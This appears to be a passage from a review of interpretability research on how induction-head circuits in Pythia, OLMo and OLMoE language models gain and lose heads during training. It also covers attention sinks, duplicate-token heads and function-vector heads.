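where $p_i$ is the share of the output's squared size that lies along direction $i$. For Pythia's strongest final induction head, this rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, when the head did not yet attend to B. The ratio also rises in heads that go on to do other things, so it can't predict which heads will join the induction circuit.

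To compare the early circuit $F$ with the final circuit $E$, Xu used the Jaccard overlap, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$J = \frac{|F \cap E|}{|F \cup E|}$$

The counts in the table follow from the overlaps, circuit sizes and losses that Xu reports.

| Model | Early heads | Lost later | Gained later | Final heads | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
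| OLMo 1B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.29 |

The overlaps are similar, but the circuits changed in different ways. OLMo's grew in the ordinary way, starting with one head and gaining two. Pythia and OLMoE each lost three of their five early heads, including some of the strongest. The selectivity of OLMoE's top two heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1.

With so few heads, one borderline head can change the overlap considerably. One of Pythia's lost heads fell from 164 to about the threshold of 50, and if it had stayed just above, the overlap would have been 0.5. Xu found overlaps between 0.2 and 0.5 for thresholds from 30 to 100, so "a third" is a rough figure, but the membership changes substantially at any of these thresholds. The results for each model also come from a single training run. In the companion paper, six runs of a 51-million-parameter model solved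 a retrieval task with different sets of heads, so another run of these larger models would probably lose and gain different heads.

Toy models usually treat a circuit as a fixed set of parts that grows to completion. In the three-factor equation, all gradients vanish once the product reaches its target, so the finished parts stop changing. A language model, however, keeps training on everything else in its text. If several heads can copy, as in Singh and colleagues' small transformer, one of them can change function without much harm to copying. A researcher who traces only the final heads back through training would miss some of the heads that copied early on, and one who tracks a single early head might see its score collapse and wrongly conclude that the model was losing the ability to copy.

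One induction head may take a long time to replace another. In the companion paper, a 124-million-parameter model kept the same five induction heads when it trained on about half a billion more tokens from a different web dataset. The checkpoints in the main study are too far apart to show how quickly the replacements happened.

### Sinks and duplicate-token heads

A head that no longer attends like an induction head might still help the model copy. Barez and colleagues point out that removing a head shows only whether the model needs it at that checkpoint. Xu therefore removed the lost heads both just after the circuit formed and at the end of training. The table gives the change in copying accuracy in percentage points.

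| Heads removed | What they became | Change early on | Change at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia's three lost heads | Attention sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| OLMoE's three lost heads | Two duplicate-token heads, one sink | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| One of those three alone | Attention sink | Not reported | −0.3 |
| Another of those three alone | Duplicate-token head | Not reported | −3.1 |

The lost heads that became attention sinks no longer mattered for copying, but the duplicate-token head that Xu tested on its own still did. Removing that head lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points from the whole model's 4.8 per cent, a loss of about two-thirds of its correct answers.

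A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to read still has to attend somewhere. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that heads often use the first token as this sink, and that its value vector tends to be small, so attending to it adds little to the head's output.

Xu argues that duplicate-token heads keep their role because finding the earlier A is one step of induction. But in the standard circuit, the induction head uses information from the previous-token head to find B directly, so it doesn't need a duplicate-token head. Xu's explanation better fits the alternative that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of A and passes on that copy's position. A duplicate-token head might also help simply by signaling that the sequence contains repetition, which could make the model more likely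 to copy.

Another OLMoE head is evidence that duplicate-token heads matter, though it doesn't show why. It never behaved like an induction head, but removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads. It is in an earlier layer than all four final induction heads, so it could supply them with information. Blocking its output to those heads alone would test this. The change from induction head to duplicate-token head occurred only in OLMoE, so it's unclear how common that change is.

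### How much later do sinks form?

Xu reports that in the two models described as trained on DCLM, a large web-text dataset, sinks form after 10 to 20 times as many tokens as induction circuits. OLMo had three induction heads by 23 billion tokens, but it took 264 billion, 11.5 times as many, for half of its heads to become sinks. OLMoE reached the same two points at 20 billion and 419 billion tokens, a factor of 21.

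The evidence shows that sinks continue to spread long after induction heads form, but not that they start 10 to 20 times later. That estimate compares the arrival of a few induction heads with the point when half of the model's heads are sinks. The gap between the first appearance of each kind is much smaller. About nine of OLMoE's 256 heads were already sinks at its first public checkpoint, where Xu also found the early induction heads. In OLMo, the counts show no sinks at 52 billion tokens and 19 at 117 billion, although elsewhere the paper puts the first one at 10 billion. In Pythia, about a tenth of the heads were sinks when Xu first detected the induction circuit.

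By the end of training, 58 per cent of Pythia's heads and 76 per cent of OLMoE's were sinks, so a head that lost its induction role would have a good chance of becoming a sink even if its earlier role had no effect. Unlike the induction circuit, the set of sinks only grew, and Xu found no head that stopped being a sink at any threshold the analysis used.

The models' training data also differ more than Xu suggests. AI2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) lists a different dataset, Dolma 1.7, as OLMo's training data. OLMoE trained on a mixture of DCLM and parts of Dolma 1.7, according to *OLMoE* (2024). The share of sinks jumped from 7 to 70 per cent between two of the OLMo checkpoints but rose gradually in OLMoE. Xu attributes the difference to OLMoE's mixture-of-experts design, but different data could also explain it. The jump may also look sharper than it was. AI2 describes releasing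 a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, which would put about 70 more between the two that Xu compared.

None of the three models developed sinks in its first two layers, and the earliest sinks appeared in the middle and later layers. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) also found that attention to the first token grew strongly in the middle-to-late layers of a model with the Pythia-410M design. Adding a gate that can reduce a head's output kept this attention much lower throughout training. Repeating Xu's analysis on a gated model would show whether induction heads still drop out when they are less likely to become sinks.

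### Heads that recognise the task

Some heads start as induction heads and later become function-vector heads, which represent the task shown by a prompt's examples. Xu's attention test can't identify function-vector heads. To find them, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer.

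Induction heads and function-vector heads rarely coincided in a comparison of 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, no head ranked in the top 2 per cent for both induction score and function-vector score. But function-vector heads also tend to have fairly high induction scores, so removing heads by one score can disable some that do the other job.

To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads this way harmed few-shot learning (learning a task from a few examples in the prompt) about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads still harmed it considerably. In the smallest model, both kinds mattered about equally, so someone who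 studied only small models would overestimate how much few-shot learning in larger ones depends on induction heads.

In models with at least 345 million parameters, Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning, the difference in loss between early and late tokens, depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, although the gap was smaller in larger models. This measure and few-shot performance capture different abilities, so induction heads can matter for predicting ordinary text even if few-shot learning mostly depends on other heads.

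Yin and Steinhardt write in their abstract that "many" function-vector heads began as induction heads, and in their summary of findings that "some" did, but they give no count. The number in any one model may be small, since the top 2 per cent of Pythia 1B's 128 heads is only about three heads. In the seven Pythia models they followed through training, these heads at first had induction scores comparable to those of other induction heads, but the scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. They found no heads that changed from function-vector heads to induction heads.

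Induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism, but some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. The heads might instead perform both functions, with their induction scores falling as they attend to more kinds of information. Removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still develop would test whether induction is a stepping stone.

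Pythia's three lost heads may therefore still be useful. Xu showed only that they no longer matter for copying random tokens. A head that attends to the first token in random text, where it has no function, could still help when a prompt contains examples of a task. Both studies used versions of Pythia 1B, so applying Yin and Steinhardt's test to Xu's checkpoints would show whether any of the three became function-vector heads.

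### A stable algorithm with changing heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that the heads performing a task can change during training while the model continues to solve it in the same way. They studied Pythia models over 300 billion training tokens and found circuits for four tasks in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. In one task, indirect object identification, the model should predict "Ann" after "When Ann and Tom met, Tom gave a book to". Some heads, called name movers, attend to the right name and copy it, while others direct the name movers away from the repeated name, "Tom".

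In Pythia-160M, one name mover took on this role after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly lost it at about 30 billion. The same model's main successor head, which makes the next item in an ordered series a more likely output, lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as another head showed more of it. Successor heads help with another of the four tasks, completing a range of years with a later year. After the circuit for identifying the indirect object formed, the model's measured reliance on each step of its method stayed fairly steady, even though individual heads changed.

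Xu found that membership also changes in the induction circuit itself, and in OLMoE, which is outside the Pythia family. The results give weaker support to the claim that the algorithm stays the same, because Xu showed that the models could still copy at the end of training but did not measure whether each step of the circuit kept the same importance. If an induction head can become a duplicate-token head and still help with copying, the division of labour among the heads may also change.

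Tigges and colleagues also found that larger models tended to have more stable circuits. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Xu's low overlaps, because the studies measured stability differently. Tigges and colleagues compared each checkpoint with earlier ones, weighting recent ones more heavily, and counted MLPs as well as heads. Xu compared the first and last versions of a circuit with only a few heads. Kendiukhov describes research on factual knowledge in which a circuit's structure changes rapidly at first and then stabilises, but those models were already trained when they began learning the new facts.

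Different model families may not use the same algorithm. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), Xu tested the indirect-object task on the final versions of the same three models. Removing previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 82 percentage points in Pythia but raised it by 6 in OLMo and 26 in OLMoE. OLMo relied most on heads that attend to the repeated name, and OLMoE on heads that attend to the other name.

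Even for Pythia, the two teams disagree about name movers. Tigges and colleagues found them in every Pythia model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, but removing Xu's name movers from Pythia 1B improved its accuracy. This may be because Xu selected heads by attention alone, whereas Tigges and colleagues included a head only if removing it also harmed performance.

### Evidence above 7 billion parameters

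No study appears to have tracked which heads make up the induction circuit throughout the training of a model above 7 billion parameters. Tigges and colleagues tested only Pythia 12B's behaviour, because finding its circuits would have taken too much computation. Pythia 12B learned the indirect-object task at about the same rate as the 160-million-parameter model, and more slowly than models of intermediate size.

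Studies of fully trained models show that some of the same phenomena exist at larger sizes. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found that Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B have attention sinks besides the usual one, which start in the middle layers.

In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looked for common computations in six models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, three of them above 7 billion. In each model, a single direction in the activations largely controlled whether a verb agreed with a singular or plural subject. Reversing the activations along this direction made the model prefer the wrong verb form. This supports the idea that models can share a computation even if different components carry it out. But Schiffman did not identify which heads produce that direction, and tested the language models only after training.

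*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the release of thousands of intermediate checkpoints from models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Researchers could use these checkpoints to test directly whether early induction heads also drop out at these sizes, and whether those heads become sinks, duplicate-token heads or function-vector heads.
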